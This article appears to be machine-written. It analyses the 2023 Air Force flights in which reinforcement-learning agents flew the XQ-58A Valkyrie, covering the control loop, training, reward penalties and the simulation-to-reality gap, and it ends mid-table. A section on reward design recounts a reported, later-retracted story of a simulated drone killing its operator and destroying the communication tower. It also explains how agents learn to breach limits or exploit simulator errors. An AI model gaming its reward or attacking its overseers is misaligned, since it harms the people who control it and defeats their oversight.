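# Machine-learning flight control agents on the XQ-58A Valkyrie in 2023

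## The two XQ-58A flights at Eglin in July and August 2023

In July and August 2023, the United States Air Force twice used neural networks to fly the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, over the Gulf of Mexico ranges of Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. On 25 July the aircraft flew for three hours, accompanied for at least part of the time by a crewed F-15E fighter. On 22 August it flew against simulated opponents, using simulated mission systems and weapons. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the networks as a step towards uncrewed aircraft that fight beside crewed ones.

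Public information about the flights comes from press releases, a few news reports and the slides of a talk, *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (2024). The talk was by Ryan Bowers, the lead test engineer, and John Thomas, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The press releases conflict in places, most importantly on whether the July flight included anything like air combat.

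### The aircraft, the teams and the terms

Kratos Defense & Security Solutions, an American drone manufacturer, builds the XQ-58A, which first flew on 5 March 2019. It is 9.1 metres long, has a wingspan of 8.2 metres and weighs at most 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg) at launch. Powered by a single small turbofan, it can reach roughly 1,050 km/h and climb to 45,000 feet. The Air Force classes it as "attritable", meaning cheap enough to risk on missions where commanders would hold back a more expensive aircraft.

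The XQ-58A needs no runway. According to The War Zone's *New Shots Of Stealthy XQ-58A Valkyrie Highlight Its Runway Independence* (2023), rockets push the aircraft off a ground launcher. At the end of a mission it flies to a set point, its engine cuts out, and it descends under a parachute, with airbags to soften the landing. A learned controller has little to do during such a launch or descent. Bowers and Thomas also show a remote pilot who could fly the aircraft himself and had to enable an "autonomy mode" before the network could take over. The network therefore almost certainly flew only part of the reported three hours, and nobody has published how large a part.

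Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), a team within the laboratory, built and trained the networks. The 40th Flight Test Squadron, part of Eglin's 96th Test Wing, ran the test flights. By November 2022 the squadron had two Valkyries, and on 15 December it flew one of them in formation with an F-16. Bowers and Thomas note that the aircraft and the networks were developed in completely separate programmes. The testers therefore had to integrate the two, which matters for the safety analysis.

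In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly takes in observations and picks an action. The agents on the Valkyrie were neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn one list of numbers into another using a great many adjustable numbers called weights. They were trained through deep reinforcement learning instead of being given rules written by programmers. In this method, the network tries out actions in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that earn a high numerical reward more likely. On the Valkyrie, the input numbers described the aircraft and its surroundings, and the output numbers were flight commands, which the aircraft's own computer turned into control surface movements and engine settings.

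A chase aircraft is a crewed aeroplane that flies near a test aircraft so that its crew can watch it. At Eglin, the chase pilot coordinated by voice with the remote pilot, an operator for the autonomy software and a test conductor who directed the sortie. The chase pilot had no link of his own to the drone, so he relied mainly on what he could see.

### The flight of 25 July

The Air Force Research Laboratory announced the first flight a week later in *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023). The release gives the flight's date, three-hour duration and location, but almost no detail about what the aircraft did. Its main substance is a quotation from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who said that the mission had "proved out a multi-layer safety framework" and that an agent had solved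 "a tactically relevant 'challenge problem'" in the air. Hamilton did not say what the problem was, but in research programmes of this kind a challenge problem is a task that the organisers set in advance to see whether a system can do it.

Lipton (2023), in the New York Times article *A.I. Brings the Robot Wingman to Aerial Combat*, reported that Major Ross Elder, a test pilot, had flown his F-15E within 1,000 feet of the Valkyrie in July while it flew on its own to assigned speeds and altitudes. Elder was looking for any difference between the computer simulations run before the flight and what the drone did. He was also looking for potentially harmful behaviour that nobody had foreseen, which worried the team more. Lipton gives no day for the flight, but he was very probably describing the 25 July sortie, the only agent-flown Valkyrie sortie that the Air Force announced for that month.

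### The flight of 22 August

*AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* (King, 2023), written for the 96th Test Wing, appeared four weeks after the second flight and called it a demonstration of "artificial intelligence-enabled air combat". The Valkyrie physically flew its manoeuvres, but everything it fought with or against was simulated. The 40th Flight Test Squadron flew the mission with support from the laboratory and Kratos. A crewed aircraft again flew alongside, and Captain Tyler Brown, the lead test aircrew, spoke of the opportunity to fly next to an aircraft with a trained AI pilot. King does not give the type of Brown's aircraft, the length of the sortie, the number of opponents, how they behaved or the result.

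Lipton's report came out on 27 August, five days after this flight, yet it describes the first fight against a simulated enemy as a future test, "slated for later this year". In that test, the drone would use its own strategy to chase and kill a "constructed" enemy over the Gulf of Mexico, which sounds much like the test King reports. The most likely explanation is that Lipton did his interviews before 22 August, but the August flight may instead have been a simpler exercise, with the full dogfight still to come. The public accounts do not settle which is correct, so they are not enough to conclude that the August flight was a complete dogfight.

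### Two official accounts of what July showed

King later described the July flight in much plainer words than Hamilton had. He wrote that it demonstrated "standard aviation tasks, navigation tasks, and safety guardrails" to reduce risk and build up safely to later tests, and he did not mention a challenge problem.

The two descriptions can both be true. "Tactically relevant" is a broad phrase that would cover flying a route around a simulated threat, which is also a navigation task. Or the agent may have attempted a separate tactical exercise that King left out. Hamilton's wording does not require a fight, though some readers took it that way. The headline of The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat 'Challenge Problem' While Under AI Control* added the words "air combat", which are not in Hamilton's sentence about the problem. The same article noted that the Air Force had given no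 further detail about the tasks.

The more modest account of the July flight has better support. King wrote from the test wing that flew the aircraft, and Lipton, who had talked to its crews, called the July flying "basic functional tests" that led up to "the real show". The two accounts are not fully independent, since both depend on people at Eglin, but they agree with each other and with ordinary flight-test practice, in which a team starts with simple manoeuvres and adds difficulty once these have gone well. The July flight was probably a build-up flight that may have included one tactical exercise of unknown difficulty, so any claim about air combat has to rest on the August flight.

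### The claim to be first

The July release also changed after publication. On 2 August, Defense Daily's *AFRL Uses Artificial Intelligence in Three Hour Sortie of XQ-58A* quoted the laboratory as calling the sortie the first flight in which AI controlled an uncrewed jet. That wording still appears in a short listing on the Edwards Air Force Base website, the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023). DefenseMirror's *AFRL Demonstrates AI piloted XQ 58A Valkyrie Uncrewed Jet Aircraft* copied a longer passage of the early text. Eglin posted a different version, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AI successfully pilots XQ-58 aircraft at Eglin*, and ASDNews' *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie Uncrewed Jet Aircraft* (2023) contains another, from 3 August.

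| Version | What flew for the first time | Where the skills would transfer | Length of the partnership behind the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early text, in DefenseMirror | AI agents controlling an uncrewed jet | "the CCA program" | two years |
| Eglin's copy, from the Air Force Research Laboratory | AI agents controlling an XQ-58A | "the CCA program" | two years |
| Copy of 3 August, in ASDNews | machine-learning-trained algorithms from the laboratory, on an XQ-58A | "the CCA program" | two years |
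| Revised text, from the Air Force Research Laboratory | machine-learning-trained algorithms from the laboratory, on an XQ-58A | "other autonomy programs" | four years |

The revised text is still dated 2 August. By 14 August, a Defense Department information centre had reposted the revised opening, with the narrower claim of a "first" and the reference to four years, so the rewording came less than two weeks after 2 August. The order of the middle rows is a guess based on the wording, because Eglin's copy has no date of its own.

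CCA, or Collaborative Combat Aircraft, is the Air Force's programme to buy at least 1,000 uncrewed jets to accompany its crewed fighters. Hamilton had originally said that the skills of future agents would be "immediately transferrable" to CCA. The revision removed the programme's name but kept the word "immediately". The change from two years to four is easier to explain. Both versions trace the work back to Skyborg, an Air Force project to build an autonomous "brain" for several types of drone. The service unveiled Skyborg in 2019, four years before the flight, and first flew its software in 2021. The laboratory gave no public reason for any of these edits, but the broad claim to be first had an obvious problem because other software had already flown uncrewed jets.

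Some of that software was autonomous, but no published description identifies it as a trained neural network. The Valkyrie had flown autonomously at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona on 9 December 2020 while an F-22 and an F-35 formed up off its wings, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Successful attritableONE (XQ-58 Valkyrie) return to flight test enables formation flight*. On 29 April 2021 the Skyborg software flew a smaller Kratos jet, the UTAP-22 Mako, for two hours and ten minutes at Tyndall Air Force Base, according to C4ISRNET's *The Air Force's first Skyborg autonomous drone prototype made its first flight* (2021). It followed navigation commands and stayed within geographical boundaries and the aircraft's flight limits, according to the caption to the U.S. Air Force's *Skyborg ACS first flight*. The Skyborg software later flew the Avenger, a larger uncrewed jet from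 General Atomics. So did an "autonomy engine" from a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The War Zone mentioned these Skyborg and DARPA flights in its report on the July sortie.

General Atomics had already flown learned agents, so the original wording cannot be defended by saying that the laboratory did not count hand-written autonomy as "artificial intelligence agents". General Atomics' *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* (2022) reports that an agent trained by reinforcement learning flew a company-owned Avenger for close to 30 minutes on 12 September 2022, changing its flight path to chase or avoid adversaries. The company's *GA-ASI Flies Multiple Missions Using Artificially Intelligent Pilots* (2023) describes tests of three deep reinforcement learning algorithms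 on the same type of aircraft three months later. One steered the real Avenger around threats, another had a real and a virtual Avenger chase a target together, and the third chose among courses of action using sensor information. Both accounts come from the manufacturer and have had no more outside checking than the laboratory's. If they are accurate, a learned agent flew an uncrewed jet ten months before the Eglin flight.

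The broad claim may still be partly true, because the Valkyrie's agent may have controlled its aircraft more directly than the General Atomics agents did. The Valkyrie's agent commanded roll rate, lift and throttle. General Atomics says its agents updated a flight path, but not whether they also commanded roll and pitch or left that to a conventional autopilot. Bowers and Thomas may have had this difference in mind when they called July the first flight test of a "group-5 UAV flown by machine learning agents". Group 5 is the top class in the American military's scheme for uncrewed aircraft, covering those that weigh more than 1,320 pounds and operate above 18,000 feet. The Avenger is also in Group 5, so their claim is true only if "flown" means more than updating a flight path.

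The laboratory's revised claim is much narrower than the original and, as far as outsiders can tell, sound. It covers only agents that the laboratory developed and trained with machine learning, flying on an XQ-58A. General Atomics developed its own agents and flew them on a different aircraft. Nothing published about the Valkyrie's earlier autonomous flights mentions a trained network. AACO's agents had flown before July, but on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 with pilots on board.

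### The photograph

Many reports of the July flight carried the same official picture of an F-15E in formation with a Valkyrie. According to the caption, AACO's agents were flying the drone. The War Zone dated its image of such a pair to 25 July, the day of the flight.

The picture's identifier, 230407-F-NS874-1002, begins with a date (year, month, day), as military photographers' identifiers do. The identifier indicates 7 April 2023, 109 days before the flight. The picture's entry in the Defense Department's image library, Wiles's *AI agents pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie* (2024), also gives 7 April as the date Staff Sergeant Blake Wiles took it.

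These codes can be wrong. A launch picture in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AI-Enabled Air Vehicle Accomplishes Tactical Testing* (2023) has the code 230907 (7 September), but its caption dates the launch to 22 August. McIntire's picture of a 3 October flight, in *Marine Corps XQ-58A Valkyrie completes first flight* (2023), has a code for 4 October. Both codes are late, as they would be if somebody assigned them when processing the pictures. A code dated months before the event would need some other mistake, such as a wrong camera clock or a typing error. McIntire's entry also shows that the library's date field and the identifier can differ, so their agreement on 7 April is slight evidence for that date.

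If the April date is right, the caption is probably wrong about who was flying. The laboratory probably illustrated its announcement with a picture from an earlier test and wrote the caption to suit the news. It is far less likely that an agent flew the Valkyrie in April, which would mean that July was not the first time. Either way, the picture does not show the July sortie. The evidence that an F-15E flew alongside in July is Lipton's reporting on Elder.

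### What the Air Force has not published

Both flights were "successful" in the Air Force's words, but it has released neither the criteria for success nor the data that would let anyone else apply them. The missing facts include:

- the content of the July challenge problem, and any score for either flight, including whether the agent won or lost against its simulated opponents;
- the number of test points (separate planned trials within a sortie) and the minutes that the agent spent in control;
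- the number of interventions, meaning the times that an automatic limit or a person switched the agent off, if that happened at all;
- the design of the networks: their size, their structure, how many there were, and whether the same ones flew in July and August.

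## What the agent controlled and how it was trained

According to slides by Bowers and Thomas, the agent received the state of the aircraft, the safety limits and data on "external entities", and sent back three commands: load factor, roll rate and throttle. Load factor, written n_z, is lift divided by weight, so it is 1 in level flight. Roll rate is how fast the aircraft rotates about its long axis, in degrees per second.

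### One pass round the control loop

The agent worked in a loop with the host flight computer, which is the XQ-58A's own computer. One pass went as follows:

1. The host flight computer sent the agent the current state of the aircraft and the limits in force.
2. The agent's network combined these numbers with the data on external entities and calculated a load factor, a roll rate and a throttle setting.
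3. The agent sent the three commands to the host flight computer, which cut back any that were too large.
4. The host flight computer moved the control surfaces and set the engine to produce what the agent had asked for.
5. The aircraft responded, its sensors measured the new state, and the next pass began.

Bowers and Thomas do not give the number of passes per second or list all the measurements that made up the aircraft's state. Their diagram shows the aircraft's protective software using airspeed, altitude, load factor and attitude (the angles of the nose and wings to the horizon), and the agent almost certainly needed these too. For comparison, Tunnel, a small F-16 simulator that Search wrote as an Air Force test pilot, represents the aircraft's state as a list of 16 numbers, including roll, pitch, yaw, airspeed and position (Search, 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft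 Reinforcement Learning*).

The network's inputs also include the safety limits, such as the altitude floor. If the floor varies between simulated training flights and the network receives its current value each time, one network can learn to respect many different floors. Testers can then raise the floor for a particular flight without retraining. A network trained with only one floor would not have learned to respond to changes in that input. AACO has not said whether it varied the limits during training.

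"External entities" could include opponents, the F-15E flying beside the Valkyrie, or both. According to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, AACO's goal was an autopilot that could fly and navigate an aircraft, carry out reconnaissance, and fight beyond visual range, using missiles against opponents too far away to see. An agent with that job needs the positions and movements of its opponents. It is unclear whether the agent on the Valkyrie also received the position of the real F-15E. If it did not, it could not avoid the chase aircraft, and only the people involved could keep the two apart.

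### The flight computer beneath the agent

Control engineers usually divide the control of an aircraft into nested loops. An inner loop measures the aircraft's rotation and adjusts the control surfaces many times a second to keep the aircraft steady and produce the motion that a pilot or program commands. An outer loop determines which motion to command. The Valkyrie's agent was an outer-loop controller. It could command a roll rate of 20 degrees a second, but the host flight computer calculated how far to move each surface to achieve it.

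This division of work is an inference from the commands, since Kratos has not published the flight computer's control laws. The inference is safe because the commands were a load factor and a roll rate, which something had to convert into control-surface positions. The aircraft could also fly without the agent. The abstract of a paper by Bowers and Thomas, reproduced in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper*, mentions a "traditional autopilot" that flew parts of a sortie.

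Pilots of modern fighters depend on an inner loop in the same way. The F-16's designers gave up some natural stability for agility, so the aircraft does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, and its flight control system must constantly correct it. Search repeats a saying that the pilot does not fly the F-16 directly but sends the flight control system a "request".

Outer loops can issue commands at different levels. In *BVR Gym* (2024), a simulator for training agents in beyond-visual-range combat, the agent sets a heading, an altitude and a thrust, and other software works out the turns and climbs. The Valkyrie's agent worked a level lower, commanding roll rate. A roll-rate command does not specify a final bank angle, so an aircraft rolling from wings level at 20 degrees a second reaches a 60-degree bank after three seconds and is upside down after nine, unless the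 command changes. The agent therefore had to control the bank angle itself, and a badly trained agent could have rolled the aircraft over even with the flight computer working perfectly.

*A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) went further and trained a network to do the inner loop's work in simulation. The network sets the angles of the ailerons, elevator and rudder, which roll, pitch and yaw the aircraft. Its reward at each step is a weighted sum of three terms:

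reward = c₁ × alive + c₂ × track + c₃ × action

The "alive" term concerns staying in flight. The "track" term is the negative of the mean squared error between the target and actual pitch and roll angles. The "action" term is −√(δa² + δe² + δr²), where the δs are the commanded deflections of the aileron, elevator and rudder. It is meant to smooth the control signals, but it depends only on the size of the deflections at one moment, not on how fast they change, so a network could still move the surfaces rapidly back and forth through small angles with little penalty.

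A learned inner loop would have made the Valkyrie tests considerably riskier. The force from a control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so the same deflection has about four times the effect at twice the speed. A network trained on slightly wrong figures for this force would correct too much or too little, and too much correction with a short delay can start a growing oscillation. The aircraft could go out of control within a second or two, before a remote pilot could react. A poor command from an outer-loop agent is more likely to produce a stable turn in the wrong direction, which gives people longer to notice.

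Search writes that an agent that directly controls the surfaces is unlikely to succeed. His evidence is weak, because he cites an article on the website of a flight-simulation game, and the 2022 framework is a counterexample, at least in simulation. Still, AACO had little to gain from risking direct control, because the aircraft already had a working inner loop.

### A turn in numbers

An aircraft turns by banking, so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. The vertical part of the lift must still equal the weight if the aircraft is to stay level, which means that a steeper bank needs more lift. For a level turn at speed V, with bank angle φ and gravitational acceleration g (9.81 m/s²), the formulas are:

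- bank angle: cos φ = 1 / n_z
- turn rate, in radians per second: ω = g √(n_z² − 1) / V
- radius: R = V² / (g √(n_z² − 1))

An aircraft turning at 200 m/s (720 km/h) with a load factor of 2 has a bank angle of 60 degrees, since the cosine of that angle is 1/2. The square root of 2² − 1 is 1.73, so the turn rate is 9.81 × 1.73 / 200 = 0.085 radians per second, or about 4.9 degrees per second. The radius is 40,000 / (9.81 × 1.73), or about 2.35 km, and a full circle takes 74 seconds. At the same speed and a load factor of 3, the aircraft would turn at 7.9 degrees per second with a radius of 1.44 km.

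To enter the 2 g turn from level flight, the agent could command a roll rate of 30 degrees a second for two seconds and then zero. During the roll it would have to raise the load factor to 1.15 at 30 degrees of bank and 2 at 60 degrees. It would also need more throttle, because the drag from producing lift grows with the square of the lift. At the same speed, that drag is four times as large at 2 g as in level flight.

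If the agent rolled correctly to a 60-degree bank but left the load factor at 1, the vertical part of the lift would support only half the aircraft's weight. The aircraft would accelerate downwards at about 4.9 m/s² and lose some 60 metres in the first five seconds. A 60-degree bank is routine for a jet, and a load factor of 1 is normal in level flight, but the agent had to learn how to combine the two commands.

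### Learning by trial and error

AACO taught its agents this coordination through deep reinforcement learning. Bowers and Thomas name the method, as does the Eglin release on the August flight, which DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, reposted. The agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a neural network. After each action, the simulator calculates what happens next, and a reward function written by the designers gives the result a numerical score. The algorithm updates the policy after many such steps.

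An action can pay off much later, so the algorithm adds up future rewards, usually with a discount:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of its full value.

During training, the network usually chooses its actions partly at random so that it tries new ones. Suppose it would normally command a roll rate of 10 degrees a second in some situation, but by chance it commands 14. If the total reward from then on is higher than the algorithm's estimate for that situation, the algorithm shifts the policy towards 14. The difference between the total reward and the estimate is the advantage, A. A single result may be luck, which is one reason the method needs so many attempts.

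If one update changes the policy too much, the agent can lose skills that it had already learned. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a study for the RAND Corporation of learned mission planning, warned that basic reinforcement learning is inefficient and prone to this kind of "learning collapse". They called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, a step in the right direction. PPO compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the old one. If ρ is the first divided by the second, PPO adjusts the weights to increase the average of

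min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. For an action that turned out better than expected and had a probability of 10%, the formula gives no further credit once the probability reaches 12%. The policy therefore tends to change in small steps. (For continuous commands such as a roll rate, the probabilities are strictly probability densities.)

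AACO's algorithm and reward function are unpublished, as is the design of its network. PPO is a reasonable guess, since Search and the 2022 framework for the inner loop both used it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a hazard analysis of a neural-network control system, lists both PPO and VISTA, the F-16 on which AACO's agents also flew, among its abbreviations. None of this establishes which algorithm AACO used.

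An agent can also consist of several networks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent with several low-level policies and a "policy selector" that switches between them. The low-level policies stay fixed while the selector trains. AACO may have used a single network or an arrangement like this. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie* reported that the July flight used the same algorithms as the X-62A flights of December 2022. "Algorithms" could mean the same trained weights or only the same training software. The second is more plausible because the two aircraft handle differently.

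Reinforcement learning may not be the best tool for everything the Valkyrie did. In Tunnel, an F-16 has to fly about 1.5 nautical miles down a corridor four wingspans wide without touching the walls. Search trained two types of network on this task with PPO, and neither got through reliably. A hand-written controller did, using two short formulas that set a load factor and a roll command from the aircraft's distance to the centre line and the change in that distance. A network trained to copy an autopilot also did better than the PPO networks. This was a week-long study to demonstrate a simulator, and a team with more time and computing power would probably have got better results from PPO. But the results support Search's advice to use the simplest method that works reliably.

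By that standard, a conventional autopilot was the better choice for the "standard aviation tasks" and "navigation tasks" that King reported from July. The argument for a learned agent rests on air combat, where the right move depends on an opponent and nobody can write good rules for every situation. July's simpler tasks were useful mainly for checking whether a trained network would fly a real Valkyrie as it had flown the simulated one.

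### The simulator

AFRL (the Air Force Research Laboratory) wrote in its caption to the photograph of the F-15E and the Valkyrie that the algorithms "matured during millions of hours in high fidelity AFSIM simulation events", as well as in ten sorties on the X-62A and in ground tests. AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, is government-owned software for simulating military operations. DSIAC (2023) lists its main users as the Defense Department's acquisition, operations analysis and research communities. In November 2025, DefenseScoop (2025) reported on an Air Force request to industry that still named AFSIM among the "service-approved tools" for wargaming.

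AFSIM is a set of parts for building simulations. Users build an aircraft from a model of how it moves, called a "mover", and add sensors, communications and weapons. They write its tactics in a scripting language. According to AFRL's *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022), a handout for prospective users, these parts range from "detailed physics-based to simple effects representations". A scenario can run in real time with people taking part, or without people, in which case it need not run in real time.

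The name AFSIM therefore does not settle how accurately the simulator reproduced the Valkyrie's flight. Analysts commonly use such software to study whole missions, where it matters more which side detects the other first than how an aircraft responds to its ailerons. For that purpose a point-mass model is often enough. It treats the aircraft as a single moving point, and with γ now standing for the angle of climb, T for thrust, D for drag and m for mass, it needs only four rates of change:

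- heading: g n_z sin φ / (V cos γ)
- angle of climb: g (n_z cos φ − cos γ) / V
- bank angle: the roll rate
- speed: (T − D) / m − g sin γ

The Valkyrie agent's commands fit this model because load factor and roll rate appear in it directly, and the throttle sets the thrust. A computer can calculate the four rates very quickly, which would have made the model convenient for training. The model leaves out the inner loop, including any delay between commanding a roll rate and reaching it. A more detailed model adds the forces and moments that rotate the aircraft. Search's F-16 model, for example, has 13 equations.

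AACO may well have used something more detailed, since AFSIM accepts plug-ins and the caption says "high fidelity". But that phrase could refer to the flight model, the radars and missiles, or both, and standards for high fidelity vary. The 2021 AlphaDogfight paper found that most earlier work on deep reinforcement learning for air combat either reduced the agent's actions to high-level behaviours or used low-fidelity simulation. It described the simulator it used, JSBSim, as uniquely high-fidelity among those in related work, which included a study in AFSIM. Zhang and colleagues, who also used AFSIM, recommended balancing a simulation's speed against its accuracy, because an agent gets less practice in the same amount of time when the simulation is more accurate.

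### What "millions of hours" means

One million hours is 114 years of continuous flight. Simulating that much in a day means running about 41,700 times faster than real time (1,000,000 divided by 24), but many copies of the simulation can share the work and pool their experience. If each copy ran at 20 times real time, about 2,100 copies would be enough, or 21 if the work were spread over 100 days. AACO used large computers to train its agent. AACO's programme manager, Terry Wilson, mentioned "high-performance computing" in the U.S. Air Force's announcement of the July flight.

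Test pilots have described the training in runs, each much shorter than an hour. The War Zone quoted Major Ross Elder, the F-15E pilot from July, as saying that in 24 hours an agent might train "many millions of times" on something the team had seen only once or twice in reality. If a run lasts two minutes, a million runs take about 33,000 hours. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in the same video that nobody could do this in a real aircraft, since an hour in an F-16 costs tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 an hour, a million hours would cost $20 billion.

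These hours measure how much the agent practised and should not be counted as a million hours of evidence that it is safe. Early in training the network flies badly, and its weights keep changing, so most of the hours were flown by versions that were never used on an aircraft. Any errors in the simulator also affect all of the hours. If the simulated Valkyrie rolls slightly faster than the real one, another million hours will only make the agent better at flying the simulated version, unless the designers deliberately vary the simulator.

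Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in research on simulated air combat. Most of the agents they reviewed were tailored to their training environment and could fail in a slightly different one. A better measure would be to fix the agent's weights after training and test it in scenarios, and preferably in a simulator, that were not used in training. AACO may have done this, but it has published no results.

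### Why a penalty does not guarantee obedience

Bowers and Thomas write that the agents "were trained to stay within limits", but don't explain how. The usual way is to subtract points from the reward whenever the agent breaks a limit. Another is to end the simulated flight when that happens, so the agent earns no further reward. Both methods discourage breaking limits, but an agent can still learn to break one if doing so earns more reward overall.

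Suppose an agent can earn 60 points by taking a cautious route well above its altitude floor, or 80 by taking a lower route with a 5% chance of breaching the floor. If a breach deducts 200 points, the lower route averages 80 − 0.05 × 200 = 70 points. Training will then favour the lower route, and an agent that learns to maximise its average score will breach the floor about once in every 20 flights.

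A penalty of 1,000 points cuts the value of the lower route to 30, so the cautious route scores higher. But with the same penalty, the lower route would still score higher if its chance of a breach were below 2%. With a penalty of 10,000 points, that threshold falls to 0.2%. No finite penalty reduces it to zero, and if the penalty is very large, the agent may learn to stay so far from the floor that it never practises the manoeuvres it is supposed to learn.

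Discounting weakens the penalty further. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a 1,000-point penalty for a breach 30 seconds away counts for only about 49 points when the agent chooses the manoeuvre that leads to it. Designers can raise γ closer to 1, but this usually makes learning slower and less stable.

Even if the penalty made obedience the best choice in every case, the network might not have learned to obey every time. Training adjusts the weights using situations that come up in the simulator, and the network's output may be wrong in rare or unfamiliar ones. In Search's Tunnel, for example, touching a wall ended the attempt, and the rewards for getting further down the corridor rose from 100 points to 38,000, so a crash forfeited the larger rewards further on. The agents trained by reinforcement learning still hit the walls.

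Designers can also choose the wrong reward. Zhang and colleagues warned that reward functions can change an agent's behaviour drastically and in unexpected ways. Colonel Tucker Hamilton gave an example at a London conference in 2023. As quoted by Gizmodo Australia, he described a simulated drone that killed its operator for interfering with its attacks and, when it lost points for this, destroyed the operator's communication tower instead. Defense One (2023) reported that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military.

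Bowers and Thomas list seven safety measures used by the Valkyrie's testers. One was training the network with rewards, and the other six did not depend on what it had learned.

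## From simulation to a real aircraft

AACO's agent learned on a simulated aircraft, and no simulation matches a real aircraft exactly. Engineers call the differences the simulation-to-reality gap. Bowers and Thomas list the move from simulation to "real life" as a safety concern, along with the difficulty of explaining a network's decisions.

### Why a trained agent can fail in flight

Training fits the network's weights to the simulated aircraft. If the real aircraft has 10% more drag in a turn, a throttle setting that held speed in training will let the real aircraft slow down. At the same load factor, its turn will also tighten as it slows.

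Engines and control surfaces also take time to respond. A turbofan may need several seconds to go from idle to full thrust, but a simple simulator can change the thrust instantly. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025), a study of a small drone, describes a thrust model that imitates the real machine's lag. It also lists wind turbulence and sensor errors among the causes of the gap between simulation and reality. An upward gust of 5 m/s tilts the airflow over the wings of an aircraft flying at 200 m/s by about 1.4 degrees, which raises the load factor without any command from the agent.

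Delay can cause trouble even if every part works as designed. Suppose 0.2 seconds pass between a measurement of the bank angle and the agent's response taking effect. An aircraft rolling at 90 degrees a second rolls another 18 degrees in that time, so if the agent stops the roll when it receives a reading of 60 degrees, the aircraft ends up at 78 degrees. A level turn would then need 4.8 g instead of 2 g, and at 2 g the aircraft would accelerate downwards at about 5.7 m/s².

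Delay can also turn a good correction into an oscillation. Take an agent that commands a roll rate proportional to its error in bank angle:

roll rate = k × error

Without delay, the error shrinks smoothly for any positive k, so training in a simulator without delay tends to favour a large k, which corrects errors faster. With a delay of τ seconds, the error dies away only if kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At k = 10 per second, an error of 9 degrees produces a command of 90 degrees a second. If the delay is 0.2 seconds, kτ is 2, and the aircraft swings further to each side until the commands reach their limits. To avoid any overshoot, k would have to be below about 1.8, and the command for the same error would be only 16 degrees a second. A neural network's response is often roughly proportional to the error close to a steady bank angle, although the network can follow a far more complicated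 rule.

An agent may also learn to depend on the simulator's mistakes. If a simulated wing keeps producing lift at an angle where the real wing would stall, turning at that angle earns extra reward, and the algorithm reinforces that behavior. The longer the agent practices, the more likely it is to find such a mistake.

Simulated flights can also end too early. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor trained in a simulator that stopped each engagement when the interceptor reached its target, so training never covered the seconds after a hit. In real flights against a stationary virtual target, the aircraft flew through the target and carried on. In three of six engagements, it then manoeuvred aggressively to get the target back into view.

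### The gap measured on small drones

Published figures for the gap between simulation and real flight come mostly from small drones. In *ASTER* (2026), a quadrotor with a load hanging beneath it flew a single loop in 0.98 seconds in simulation and 1.34 seconds in reality, which is 37% longer. On a track with two loops, the times were 2.87 and 3.14 seconds, a difference of 9%. The top speeds agreed to within 6% on both tracks, so comparing them alone would have missed the differences in time. *ASTER* calls these differences slight, which understates the one for the single loop.

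*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compares several learned controllers for a small drone, using a measure that multiplies each tracking error by the elapsed time and adds up the results, so errors that persist count for more than errors that quickly disappear. This measure was 35–60% higher in experiments than in simulation, although every controller eventually settled on its target. Eventual settling is not enough for an aircraft near an altitude floor, because the aircraft could dip below the floor before it settles.

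These percentages do not apply to a jet. Search warns that differences in speed and manoeuvrability would probably invalidate conclusions about high-performance aircraft that were based on drone simulations. But the figures show that a controller can complete its task in the air and still fall well short of its simulated performance.

### The steps before the Valkyrie flight

When a learned controller fails on its first flight, the cause can be hard to find. The interceptor's early flights were unsuccessful, and the researchers could not tell whether the problem was in the controller or in the system that located the target. Telemetry was also arriving 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 in training. The researchers replaced the real target with a virtual one, whose position was known without a camera, and the controller could then intercept it.

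Testing in steps serves the same purpose, since each step adds a few new sources of error. For the Valkyrie, the U.S. Air Force caption lists AFSIM simulations, ten sorties on the X-62A, hardware-in-the-loop tests with the XQ-58A and ground tests. The Air Force has not published the results of any step, so the table below shows what each could reveal in principle.

| Step | Errors it can expose | Errors it cannot expose |
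|---|---|---|
| AFSIM | Poor tactics, a badly chosen reward, broken limits in simulated situations | Mistakes in AFSIM's own models of the aircraft, sensors and weather |
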